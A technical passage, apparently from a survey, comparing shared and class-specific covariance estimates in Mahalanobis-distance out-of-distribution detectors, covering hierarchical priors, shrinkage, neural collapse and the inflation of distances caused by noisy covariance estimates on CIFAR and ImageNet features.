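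Cross-validation is a poor way to set the weights for an OOD detector, though. Ramey, Stein and colleagues (2016), in *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, call it computationally burdensome even for classification. It also chooses the weights that minimise classification errors, which are a weak guide when the class means lie far apart, as they do in an accurate network. Friedman notes that almost any reasonable method classifies well in that case.

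### A probability for classes nobody has seen

Linderman and colleagues start from a model that includes unfamiliar inputs from the outset. A Dirichlet process mixture has no fixed number of classes, so a new input always has some probability of belonging to a class that is absent from the training data. For an input with features $z$,

$$P(\text{class } c\mid z)\;\propto\; N_c\,p_c(z),\qquad P(\text{new class}\mid z)\;\propto\;\alpha\,p_{\text{new}}(z).$$

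Here $p_c$ is the model's predictive density for new members of class $c$, given its training examples. The density $p_{\text{new}}$ is an average over possible classes, weighted by the model's prior. The constant $\alpha$ plays the same role as the count $N_c$, as if the training set had contained $\alpha$ examples of unseen classes.

Dividing the total for the known classes by the term for a new one gives the odds that the input is familiar. In logarithms, these odds are

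$$L(z)-\log\frac{\alpha}{N},\qquad L(z)=\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\pi_c\,\frac{p_c(z)}{p_{\text{new}}(z)} .$$

So $\alpha$ only sets the threshold, and $L(z)$ alone determines how the detector ranks inputs. (The paper's printed version combines two ways of scaling the class sizes. They differ by the constant $\log C$, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

Now suppose that all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$ and that their means come from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_m$. A member of an unseen class varies both because its class mean is unknown and because members differ from that mean, so $p_{\text{new}}$ is a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_m+\Sigma$. Each ratio in the sum then compares a class Gaussian with a much wider one, just as the relative Mahalanobis distance does. Linderman and colleagues prove that

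$$L(z)\;\approx\;-\tfrac12\,s_{\text{rel}}(z)+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|},$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of all the data without labels. The last term is constant, so the score is nearly half the relative distance with its sign reversed.

The proof assumes that the classes are equally large and have the same true covariance, and that the data have no heavy tails. It also requires enough examples in each class and a within-class variance that is small compared with the overall variance in every direction. Under these conditions, with high probability, the two sides differ by less than $\log C$ plus a small amount. The $\log C$ term is the gap between summing over classes and taking the nearest one, and more data cannot remove it.

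The condition on the variances fails in every direction that cancels out of the relative distance, which for a CIFAR-10 network means at least 503 of the 512 directions. The two scores still had the same AUROC to within 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because Linderman and colleagues set $\Sigma_m$ to the covariance of the observed class means for these datasets, a choice that the theorem does not cover. Adding the within-class covariance to that gives exactly $\Sigma_0$, so the wide Gaussian in their model is the same one that the relative distance subtracts.

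### The prior as a number of imaginary examples

This reading of the relative distance makes explicit its assumption that all classes have equal covariances, which can then be replaced. Linderman and colleagues found that class covariances in ImageNet features differ by more than sampling error would explain, so they gave each class its own covariance and placed a prior on it. Their full covariance model uses an inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard prior for covariance matrices, centred on the shared covariance. A parameter $\nu_0$, which must exceed $d+1$, controls how tightly the class covariances cluster around that centre.

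The effect is shrinkage towards the shared covariance. If one ignores the uncertainty about the class mean, the expected covariance of class $c$ after seeing its data is

$$w_c\,\Sigma+(1-w_c)\,\Sigma_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{\nu_0-d-1}{\nu_0+N_c-d-1}.$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding $\nu_0-d-1$ imaginary examples whose covariance is the shared one. With 768 features, 1,300 images in the class and $\nu_0=2069$, the prior adds 1,300 imaginary examples to the 1,300 real ones, so the shared covariance gets a weight of one half. In a class with only 100 images, the same prior would give it a weight of 93%. As $\nu_0$ grows without limit, every class's estimate approaches the shared covariance, and as $\nu_0$ falls towards $d+1$, each class's estimate comes to depend only on its own images.

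This is the same average as in Friedman's first formula. Dividing the top and bottom of that formula by $1-\lambda$ shows that it adds $\lambda N/(1-\lambda)$ imaginary examples to each class. Because that number depends on the size of the whole training set, the same $\lambda$ can produce very different amounts of sharing on different datasets. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, a $\lambda$ of about 0.001 gives the shared covariance a weight of one half. The smallest positive value in Friedman's simulations, 0.125, would give it more than 99%.

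Linderman and colleagues set the weight differently. They choose the $\nu_0$ that makes the training features most probable under the whole model, using an expectation-maximisation algorithm that typically converges in about ten rounds. This requires no OOD data or cross-validation. The resulting densities $p_c$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are multivariate Student's t distributions, which resemble Gaussians but have heavier tails because they account for uncertainty about each covariance.

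### One variance per direction

Even with a prior, the full model requires estimating about 295 million covariance entries for 1,000 classes, because each symmetric 768 × 768 matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. The diagonal model sets all correlations within a class to zero, which leaves one variance per axis for each class, or 768,000 in total.

Ignoring correlations between features would be a bad approximation on the original axes, so Linderman and colleagues first rescale the features to have an overall variance of 1 in every direction, then rotate them so that the average within-class covariance is diagonal. Individual classes still have some correlations after this, but fewer on average.

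The diagonal model also has a separate prior strength $\nu_{0,j}$ for each axis $j$, which gives the shared variance a weight of roughly $\nu_{0,j}/(\nu_{0,j}+N_c)$ on that axis. It can therefore treat the classes' variances as nearly identical along one axis and quite different along another, while the inverse-Wishart prior applies one strength to all axes.

This model misses a pattern in ImageNet features, where a class with above-average variance along one axis tends to have above-average variance along most others. The coupled diagonal model therefore gives each class a scale factor that multiplies its expected variances along all axes. The factor is below 1 for a compact class and above 1 for a diffuse one, which is the difference between classes A and B in the two-dimensional example. The scale factor has no exact formula, but because it is a single number per class, a program can try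 a grid of values and average over them.

### Simulated classes

To see when a prior helps, Linderman and colleagues simulated ten classes with two features and 20 training examples each. They drew the class covariances from the inverse-Wishart prior at different values of $\nu_0$, and the outliers from $p_{\text{new}}$. When $\nu_0$ was small, the class covariances differed strongly, and the models with class-specific covariances detected outliers considerably better than the relative distance, with the full model improving the most. The model with a shared covariance matched the relative distance, as the theory predicts.

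They then fixed $\nu_0$ at 4, where the classes differ strongly, and varied the number of examples per class. They also added a relative distance that uses each class's own covariance with no prior. This distance did much worse than the hierarchical models when examples were scarce and almost as well when they were plentiful. At 20 examples per class, $\nu_0=4$ corresponds to a weight of only 5% on the shared covariance, so even a weak prior can help.

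These tests favour the hierarchical models because both the classes and the outliers are generated under the full model's assumptions. A simulation with two features and 20 examples per class also does not resemble ImageNet, which has fewer than two training images per class for each of the 768 features.

### Results on real images

The real test used the OpenOOD benchmarks, with features from a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a vision transformer for ImageNet-1K. Each cell gives the average AUROC on near and far OOD data, in percent:

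| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 88.4 / 91.8 | 80.6 / 79.3 | 77.3 / 88.6 |
| Plain distance | 85.4 / 90.2 | 58.9 / 69.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 |
| Relative distance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 80.0 / 92.6 |
| Mixture, shared covariance | 89.8 / 92.4 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.3 / 92.7 |
| Mixture, full covariances | 90.6 / 93.5 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 70.7 / 86.3 |
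| Mixture, diagonal | 89.1 / 90.9 | 79.2 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 90.9 |
| Mixture, coupled diagonal | 88.3 / 90.7 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, the full model did best on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. It beat the relative distance by about one point, compared with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points across three training runs. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, every class-specific model did worse than the relative distance. On ImageNet, the full model lost 9.4 points on near-OOD data and 6.3 on far-OOD data, while the coupled diagonal model gained 1.0 on near-OOD data and lost 1.9 on far-OOD data.

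That one-point gain on ImageNet comes almost entirely from SSB-hard, where AUROC rose from 72.8% to 74.5%. On NINCO, the hand-checked dataset, it rose only from 87.3% to 87.5%. The gain also depends on the change of axes. On the original features, the coupled diagonal model scored 79.5% on near-OOD data, slightly below the relative distance. But on CIFAR-10, the change of axes lowered the same model's near-OOD score from 90.1% to 88.3%. A user without OOD data would have no obvious way to choose between the two versions.

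The class-specific models also classified ImageNet images less accurately. The full model reached 76.8% and both diagonal models 76.5%, compared with 80.4% for the shared covariance. This need not matter in practice, because a detector can use the network's softmax layer to predict classes, as DDU does. Higher accuracy did not reliably mean better detection. The coupled diagonal model had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but was the best at detecting near-OOD data there. On CIFAR-100, the full model classified slightly more accurately than the relative distance (76.6% against 76.1%) but detected OOD data less well.

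### Why the full model failed on ImageNet

Linderman and colleagues suspected that the full model overfits high-dimensional features despite its prior. Random-matrix theory shows how much noise can remain. Suppose every class had the same true covariance, with 768 features and 1,300 images per class. The variances of a class's sample covariance would then range from about 0.05 to 3.1 times their true values. Averaging the sample covariance equally with the true shared covariance narrows the range to about 0.5 to 2.1, but each class still has hundreds of directions in which its estimated variance is wrong, and these directions differ between classes.

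The full model lost only one or two points on CIFAR-100, which has even fewer images per class for each feature, so scarce data cannot be the whole explanation. The CIFAR features may vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, as Ndiour and colleagues found for another ResNet-18.

The other possible cause is the prior itself, which applies a single strength $\nu_0$ to all 768 directions. If classes differ a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, no single value suits both. The success of the diagonal models on near-OOD data fits this explanation, but it fits the overfitting explanation equally well because those models also have far fewer parameters.

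To test the effect of dimension, the researchers reduced the ImageNet features with PCA before fitting the models. The full model's detection stopped improving at 128 dimensions. The diagonal models did considerably better, and the simple diagonal model outperformed the shared covariance at every dimension tried on near-OOD data, but only at the lower dimensions on far-OOD data.

The way the algorithm sets $\nu_0$ probably contributed too. A large enough value would have brought every class's covariance close to the shared one, which detected OOD images much better. But the algorithm searches for the value that best explains the training features, which may not be the value that gives the best detector.

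As a compromise, Linderman and colleagues suggest giving each class a covariance matrix that is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a diagonal one. The low-rank part describes correlations along a few main directions, and the diagonal part treats the remaining variation in each feature as independent. With ten main directions and 768 features, this takes at most 8,448 numbers per class, about 3% as many as a full covariance matrix.

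### Shrinkage in detectors from 2026

No detector seems to have used a low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance for each class yet. *ReMaD* (2026) uses a low-rank method, but on the shared covariance. It keeps the directions that hold most of the variance, typically 99%, and ignores the others when it computes distances. This removes the noisiest directions but risks losing the evidence in them. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, such directions held most of the evidence on house numbers.

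Other recent detectors shrink a single covariance towards a multiple of the identity, which is Friedman's second correction without the first. They set the weight with Ledoit and Wolf's formula, which estimates from the training data how much shrinkage minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. *MM++* uses this method for its joined layers. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses it for the features of detected objects, with a mean for each class and a shared covariance. *CLASP* (2026) applies it to one Gaussian for all the data and adds a small constant to every variance.

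When data are very scarce, the type of correction matters little. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* includes a test with three broad types of request and five examples of each, which leaves only 15 vectors for estimating the covariance of 768 features. The uncorrected estimate had an AUROC of 71.4%. Shrinkage raised it to 94.9% with either a fixed weight of 10% or the Ledoit–Wolf weight, and dropping all correlations raised it to 94.8%.

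None of these detectors adjusts the amount of sharing to the class, although doing so seems useful for some training sets. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, studied training sets in which a few classes are common and the rest are rare. They compared a shared covariance with class-specific ones on normalised features from 11 networks trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. The shared covariance had the higher AUROC on eight networks, by up to 12.3 points, and the class-specific covariances had the higher AUROC on the other three, by up to 3.9. But they tested only full sharing and no sharing. With a prior like the inverse-Wishart, a common class would rely mostly on its own covariance and a rare one mostly on the shared covariance.

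The closest recent relative of Friedman's full method is a classifier. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, add new classes over time to a frozen CLIP network, giving each the covariance

$$(1-a)\,\Sigma+a\,\Sigma_c+b\,I,$$

with the same weight $a$ for every class and a small constant $b$. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, average accuracy was 78.7% with class-specific covariances alone and 85.2% with the shared one alone. Giving the class's own covariance a weight of 10% raised it to 86.6%.

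Wang and colleagues' result is relevant to the full model's failure, although they did not test OOD detection. Their method and Linderman's both mix each class's own covariance with the shared one. In Wang's work, a mixture that was nine-tenths shared classified better than the shared covariance alone, while on ImageNet-1K the weight that Linderman's algorithm chose led to lower accuracy. The comparison is loose because the datasets and networks differ, but a full covariance for each class may still work if it is pulled more strongly towards the shared one.

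## Do classes really differ in their covariances?

Two classes with identical true covariances will still give somewhat different estimates, because each estimate comes from a limited number of images. To show that classes really differ, one must find differences larger than this sampling noise. Linderman and colleagues tested for such differences on ImageNet features, and Müller and Hein measured how large the differences are.

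### A test against sampling noise

Linderman and colleagues compared class covariances using the Förstner-Moonen distance. For two matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ it is

$$d_{\mathrm{FM}}(\Sigma_a,\Sigma_b)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\log\lambda_i)^2},$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_a^{-1}\Sigma_b$. Each eigenvalue is the ratio of the two classes' variances along one of a set of axes. If the covariances are equal, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and so is the distance. Doubling a variance counts as much as halving it, and rescaling or rotating the features changes nothing. In the two-dimensional example from the opening section, class B has 16 times the variance of class A in both directions, so the distance is $\sqrt2\,\log 16$, or 3.9.

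The 768 features came from a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. To save computing time, the researchers kept only the 128 directions of greatest variance. They computed the distance between the covariances of every pair of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random matrices from a Wishart distribution, which describes how a sample covariance varies when the data are Gaussian. Every simulated class had the shared covariance as its true covariance and the average number of images per class, so any distance between two of these matrices was due to sampling noise.

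The distances between real classes were systematically larger. With 128 directions and about 1,280 images per class, noise alone puts two estimates of the same covariance about 5 apart. If one class had 1.5 times the variance of another in every direction, their true covariances would be 4.6 apart. Differences of this size are easy to detect with so many images.

The test leaves out 640 directions of low overall variance, which can matter as much to the Mahalanobis distance as the 128 it keeps. It also assumes Gaussian noise, but heavy-tailed features give noisier estimates.

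### Wide and narrow classes

Much of the difference between class covariances is in overall width. Linderman and colleagues plotted the variances of five random classes along every axis, and each class tended to stay above or below the average. Across all the classes, deviations from the average on different axes were strongly and positively correlated, except on the first few axes, which best separate the classes. This pattern led them to their coupled diagonal model.

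Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, where they studied why classifiers do better on some classes than on others when all have equally many training images. They examined the eigenvalues of each class's covariance in 11 pretrained networks. In a ResNet-50, the classes it classified best had smaller eigenvalues throughout than those it classified worst. One would expect this if images from a class with a wider spread more often fall on the wrong side of a boundary. In all 11 networks, differences between the classes' eigenvalues were strongly correlated with differences in accuracy.

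The network affects how widely each class spreads, though some categories may also be more varied than others. Kaushik and colleagues found that classes with similar eigenvalues in the ResNet-50 could have very different ones in a ViT-B.

### How large the differences are

A test against noise can detect even small differences if there are enough images, so it is also necessary to measure their size. Müller and Hein did this with a deviation score. For class $c$, let

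$$A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ on both sides rescales the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. For a direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top A_c u$ is then the amount by which the class's variance exceeds the shared variance, as a fraction of it. A value of 0.5 means 50% more variance than the shared covariance assumes, and −0.5 means 50% less. The score is the average square of this quantity over all directions,

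$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[(u^\top A_c u)^2\right]=\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

averaged again over the classes. Classes A and B of the two-dimensional example have variances 88% below and 88% above the shared one, which gives a score of 0.78.

Müller and Hein report these scores for three ImageNet networks, before and after normalisation:

| Network | Original features | Normalised features |
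|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The square root of the score gives a typical deviation. For SwinV2-B, this is 51% before normalisation and 35% after. For the augreg transformer, one of the few networks that normalisation did not help, it is 22%.

Sampling noise explains almost none of this. With 1,300 Gaussian feature vectors per class and identical true covariances, the expected score is about 2/1299, or 0.0015, regardless of the number of features. The lowest score in the table is more than 30 times that. Heavy tails would not explain the difference either. Even if the features followed a Laplace distribution in every direction, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian, the expected score would be only about 0.004.

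The score is much more sensitive to differences in width than to differences in shape. Let $m_c$ be the average of the eigenvalues of $A_c$, which is the class's average excess variance over all directions, and let $v_c$ be the variance of those eigenvalues. The formula then becomes

$$m_c^2+\frac{2v_c}{d+2}.$$

With the 1,024 features of SwinV2-B, the second term is $v_c$ divided by 513. A class could have double the shared variance along half its axes and none along the other half, a drastic difference in shape, and still score only 0.002. For shape alone to produce a score of 0.12, a class would need about 80 times the shared variance along ten axes and very little along the rest. That is possible but unlikely, so the published scores probably reflect mostly width and are weak evidence of whether the classes also differ in shape. The Förstner-Moonen distance would measure shape differences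 better because it gives every axis equal weight.

### Which familiar images the detector rejects

If some classes are wider than the shared covariance assumes, the detector should wrongly reject their images more often, as it did with class B in the two-dimensional example. Müller and Hein looked for this on ImageNet by setting the threshold so that the detector rejected 5% of the familiar test images, then counting how many classes the rejected images came from. They came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after.

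Müller and Hein suggest that with a perfect fit, the rejected images would come evenly from all 1,000 classes. But ImageNet's standard test split has only 50 images per class, so a detector that rejected 5% of them at random would reject none from about 77 classes. The counts of 634 and 728 should therefore be compared with about 923 rather than 1,000.

By that standard, normalisation closed about a third of the gap. The test images were the same both times, so mislabelled or unusual photographs cannot explain the increase of 94 classes. Such photographs could explain part of the remaining shortfall, and so could classes that consist of several separate clusters. The count is also coarse, because a class with one rejected image counts as much as a class with twenty.

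### Does normalisation work by evening out the widths?

Dividing each feature vector by its length could directly even out the widths of the classes. If one class has vectors twice as long as another's and spreads in proportion, it has four times the variance, and normalisation removes that difference. But normalisation also removes the variation in length within each class and stops the length of a test image's feature vector from affecting its score. Any of these changes could explain why detection improves.

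If the widths were the main reason, networks whose deviation scores fall the most should also gain the most in detection. Müller and Hein give both figures for 11 networks. In this table, "21k" marks pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K, and augreg, augreg2 and miil are training recipes:

| Network | Score, original | Score, normalised | Change in FPR95 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, miil, 21k | 0.12 | 0.09 | −16.7 |
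| ViT-B, augreg2, 21k | 0.14 | 0.07 | −16.0 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | −15.1 |
| SwinV2-B, 21k | 0.26 | 0.12 | −14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.22 | 0.12 | −9.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, 21k | 0.17 | 0.11 | −9.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.22 | 0.14 | −8.8 |
| DeiT3-B, 21k | 0.24 | 0.15 | −7.3 |
| EVA02-B, 21k | 0.21 | 0.14 | −4.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, 21k | 0.23 | 0.18 | −4.0 |
| ViT-B, augreg, 21k | 0.05 | 0.05 | +2.6 |

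The score fell for every network that improved and stayed the same for the one that got worse. But the size of the fall predicts the size of the improvement poorly. Their correlation is 0.50, and it drops to 0.14 without the augreg transformer. The miil transformer improved the most even though its score hardly changed. The relation is closer when each fall is measured as a share of the starting score, with a correlation of 0.54 among the ten networks that improved, but ten networks are too few to be sure. Normalisation reduces the differences in width but doesn't remove them, because the normalised scores are still dozens of times larger than noise would produce.

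The length of a test image's feature vector also affects detection. Müller and Hein drastically changed detection on SwinV2-B by rescaling only the OOD vectors, leaving the class means and the covariance unchanged.

Janiak and colleagues provide further evidence with their adjustable normalisation, which replaces $z$ by $z/\|z\|^{\beta}$. An exponent of 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and an exponent of 1 gives them all the same length. Negative exponents exaggerate differences in length, so with $\beta=-1$ a vector twice as long as another becomes four times as long. If equalising lengths were the whole explanation, the best exponent should always be close to 1. In a search from −2 to 2, the best values varied widely between networks and between OOD datasets, and some were negative. This evidence is not decisive, because the long vectors of some OOD images can also favour a low exponent.

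Their measurements on familiar images alone avoid that problem. They write the distance as a product,

$$D_c(z)=\|z-\mu_c\|^2\;W(z),$$

where $W(z)$ is large if the deviation from the class mean points in a direction of low shared variance. They then tracked how much the logarithm of the distance varied from one familiar image to another. As the exponent rose, the variation decreased for a BEiTv2 and a CLIP network but increased for a ViT. The two factors usually offset each other, because images far from their class mean tended to deviate in directions where the shared variance is large. Changing the lengths can upset that balance. Normalisation therefore does not make familiar images' scores more uniform in every network.

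A more direct test would leave the features unchanged and divide each class's distance by that class's relative width, $1+m_c$. This amounts to giving every class a covariance of the same shape but its own size. If this gave most of the benefit of normalisation, unequal widths would be the main problem. The coupled diagonal model includes a similar factor, but it also ignores correlations within classes, so its results cannot show whether unequal widths are the main problem.

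### What neural collapse implies

Differences between class covariances might disappear if a network trains for long enough. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. The feature vectors of each class draw together around their mean, so the within-class covariance shrinks towards zero. The class means also move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them, like the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.

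Neural collapse implies that every class covariance approaches zero, but the relative differences between the covariances can remain. Suppose training shrinks all the variances in the two-dimensional example by a factor of 10,000. Class A then has variance 0.000025 and class B has variance 0.0004, so B's variance is still 16 times A's. The Förstner-Moonen distance is still 3.9 and the deviation score is still 0.78. A shared covariance would shrink by the same factor, so a detector using it would wrongly reject the same members of B.

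As the classes shrink, an OOD input that stays at a fixed point between them ends up many more standard deviations from each, so a detector can flag it with either a shared or a class-specific covariance. This helps only if the network doesn't also draw unfamiliar inputs towards the class means.

*MahaVar*, the detector that adds the variance of an input's distances to all the classes, builds its theory on a weaker form of neural collapse. The theory assumes that the class means form a regular simplex, with every pair a distance $K$ apart. Each training vector of class $c$ must lie within a radius $\epsilon_c$ of its class mean. The radius can differ between classes as long as the largest is below $K/2$. In the limit of zero radius, an input from one class has squared distance 0 to its own mean and $K^2$ to the other $C-1$ means. The variance of these distances is

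$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

For larger radii, the paper proves upper and lower bounds around this value. It also proves that an OOD input has a lower variance if it points far enough away from every class mean. These results use ordinary Euclidean distance, and the theory requires only that the classes be compact compared with the gaps between them. The detector uses a shared covariance, but the theory gives no reason to think the classes have equal covariances.

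There is some evidence for the geometry of the means. A regular simplex with 1,000 corners needs at least 999 dimensions. Adding the variance term to normalised features raised AUROC by 1.19 points on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and by 1.20 on a Swin-B with 1,024, but by only 0.30 on a ViT-B with 768. This matches the theory, but the support is weak because it comes from only three networks, which also differ in other ways. The limit on dimensions also means that the ViT-B in Linderman and colleagues' test could not have reached full neural collapse on ImageNet.

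### Training a network to suit a shared covariance

We can also build a shared covariance into training, so that the network learns features that fit it. In *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026) replaced the softmax layer with one Gaussian per class, all with the same covariance, and trained the network to maximise the likelihood of the labelled data.

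Their first attempt failed. When the network could adjust the class means and the shared covariance freely, it placed every training vector almost exactly on its class mean and shrank the covariance almost to nothing, because a Gaussian's density grows without limit as its volume shrinks. The objective also did nothing to keep the means apart, and in a synthetic test with three classes, two merged and test accuracy was only 66.6%. In neural collapse, by contrast, the classes contract but their means stay far apart.

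The solution was to fix the means at the corners of a regular simplex and use a spherical covariance, with a single learned variance for all classes and directions. Test accuracy on the synthetic data rose to 99.4%. On real photographs, with a pretrained ResNet-50, the method roughly matched the accuracy of a softmax layer, with 96.35% against 96.30% on CIFAR-10 and 80.45% against 80.85% on CIFAR-100.

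Bolatov and colleagues then tried more flexible forms of the shared covariance with a smaller network:

| Shared covariance | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 93.38% | 90.49% | 65.20% |
| Diagonal | 93.32% | 90.31% | 65.02% |
| Full | 93.31% | 89.91% | 59.64% |

A more flexible covariance did not improve accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 the full matrix reduced it by more than five points. The paper suggests that the network can adapt its features to a spherical covariance, and that extra parameters may make training harder. All three versions share one covariance between the classes, so the comparison doesn't show whether class-specific covariances would do better, and it measures only accuracy. The training objective penalises distance from the mean equally in every class, which discourages wide classes, but a class with varied or difficult images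 could still end up wider than the rest.

Networks trained with an ordinary softmax layer can also come closer to equal covariances. The augreg and augreg2 transformers differ mainly in the learning rate and data augmentation used for fine-tuning, but on the original features augreg has a deviation score of 0.05 and augreg2 has 0.14.

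## Is there enough data to estimate a covariance for each class?

Even if each class has its own true covariance, a detector has to estimate it from that class's training images. If the estimate is noisy, the detector can identify OOD inputs less well than it would with a precise estimate of a wrong matrix, such as one shared by all classes. The noise depends mainly on the ratio of training images per class to the number of features. With the networks that Linderman and colleagues used, this ratio is about ten for CIFAR-10, less than two for ImageNet-1K and less than one for CIFAR-100.

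### Counting entries and directions

A covariance matrix for $d$ features has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, so with 768 features, separate matrices for ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 295 million in total. An ImageNet class with 1,300 images provides about a million feature values, or 3.4 for each entry of its own matrix. Having more values than entries doesn't guarantee that there is enough data, because a CIFAR-100 class has about two values per entry and its covariance matrix still has no inverse.

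A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ images has rank at most $n-1$, so the matrix for a CIFAR-100 class, with 500 images, has zero variance in at least 13 of the 512 directions. A shared matrix avoids this because each class adds its own directions. Peng and colleagues prove that the shared matrix covers every direction that any combination of the classes covers.

An invertible covariance matrix can still be a poor estimate. Inflation, in the table below, is the factor by which a familiar test image's distance exceeds its correct value on average, assuming the features are Gaussian.

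| Training data | Images per class | Features | Free entries, all classes | Inflation, class-specific | Inflation, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 1.3 million | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 13 million | no inverse | 1.01 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,300 | 768 | 295 million | 2.45 | 1.00 |

The ImageNet row is for the largest classes. Linderman and colleagues point out that a class can have fewer images than features, in which case its covariance has no inverse either.

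### Why new images look too far away

The distance is inflated because computing it involves inverting a noisy covariance matrix. Suppose the true variance in one direction is 1, and its estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimates average 1, but the distance depends on their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. Underestimating the variance therefore increases the distance more than overestimating it by the same amount reduces it.

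For Gaussian features we can calculate the effect exactly. Let $S$ be the covariance estimate from $n$ images of class $c$, with $\nu=n-1$ as the divisor. (Dividing by $n$, as in the opening section, makes almost no difference here.) The inverse of $S$ then follows an inverse-Wishart distribution with mean

$$\mathbb{E}[S^{-1}]=\frac{\nu}{\nu-d-1}\,\Sigma_c^{-1},\qquad \nu>d+1 ,$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the true covariance. A new image of the class had no part in the estimate, so its expected distance is

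$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big]=\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathbb{E}[S^{-1}]\,\Sigma_c\big)=\frac{\nu}{\nu-d-1}\,d .$$

If a class's features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new member of the class to the class mean averages $d$, the feature dimension, under the true covariance. Using a covariance estimated with $\nu$ degrees of freedom multiplies this average by about $\nu/(\nu-d-1)$. For an ImageNet class, $\nu$ is 1,299 and $d$ is 768, so the factor is 1,299/530, or 2.45. For a CIFAR-10 class with $d = 512$, it is 4,999/4,486, or 1.11. The shared covariance on CIFAR-100, also with $d = 512$, is estimated from 50,000 images and 100 class means, so $\nu$ is 49,900 and the factor is 1.01.

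This effect can't be detected from the training images' distances. The covariance was estimated from those images, so their average distance to their own class is always $d$ when the divisor is $n$, whatever the shape of the data, and no single distance can exceed $n-1$. In the ImageNet example, the training images average 768 and cannot exceed 1,299, while new images of the same class average about 1,880.

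A threshold from the training images or the chi-square table would therefore reject too many familiar images. The 95% point of the chi-square distribution with 768 degrees of freedom is 834, and almost every familiar test image would exceed it. Even the CIFAR-10 factor of 1.11 would cause many false rejections, because distances in many dimensions vary little around their average. The 95% point for 512 features is 566, but new images average 571, so the detector would reject more than half of them instead of 5%. With the shared matrix on CIFAR-100, it would reject about 7%.

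The remedy is to set the threshold on familiar images that were not used in the fit. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* computes its class means and shared covariance from every second training image, leaving the other half out of the fit. Images that the network never trained on are safer still, because the features of training images usually lie closer to their class means than those of new images.

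A single threshold cannot correct for unequal class sizes, though. With 768 features, the inflation factor is 4.34 for a class of 1,000 images and 2.45 for a class of 1,300. Even if both classes had the same true covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance of new members would average about 3,340 in the smaller class and 1,880 in the larger one. A single threshold would reject far more images from the smaller class.

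Nor does a better threshold remove the noise. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but it still suffers. In the ImageNet example, estimating the covariance multiplies the distances by 2.45, including the extra distance of an OOD input. But it multiplies the random variation among familiar images by about 3.8, from a standard deviation of 39 to about 150. For an OOD input whose features differ slightly in mean, the ratio of signal to noise falls to roughly

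$$\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{\nu}}$$

of its value under the true covariance. That is 64% for the ImageNet class and 95% for a CIFAR-10 class. Such noise could be one reason why the full hierarchical model did badly on ImageNet despite its prior.

Estimation error alone can make detection much worse, even with a shared covariance. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, researchers trained a language model on five examples of each type of request, then kept its 768 features fixed and varied the number of examples used to estimate the shared covariance. The AUROC rose from 85.0% with 60 examples to 98.9% with about 30,000, so the features contained nearly all the necessary information from the start. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, although 400 are too few to make the matrix invertible, so the researchers had to use a pseudoinverse,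 which ignores directions with no estimated variance.

### Simulations and real networks

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) studied the problem with simulated classes whose true covariance they knew. They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian, with 2,000 uncorrelated features of variance 1. They then fitted a Gaussian to the training points and measured how far the test points lay from it.

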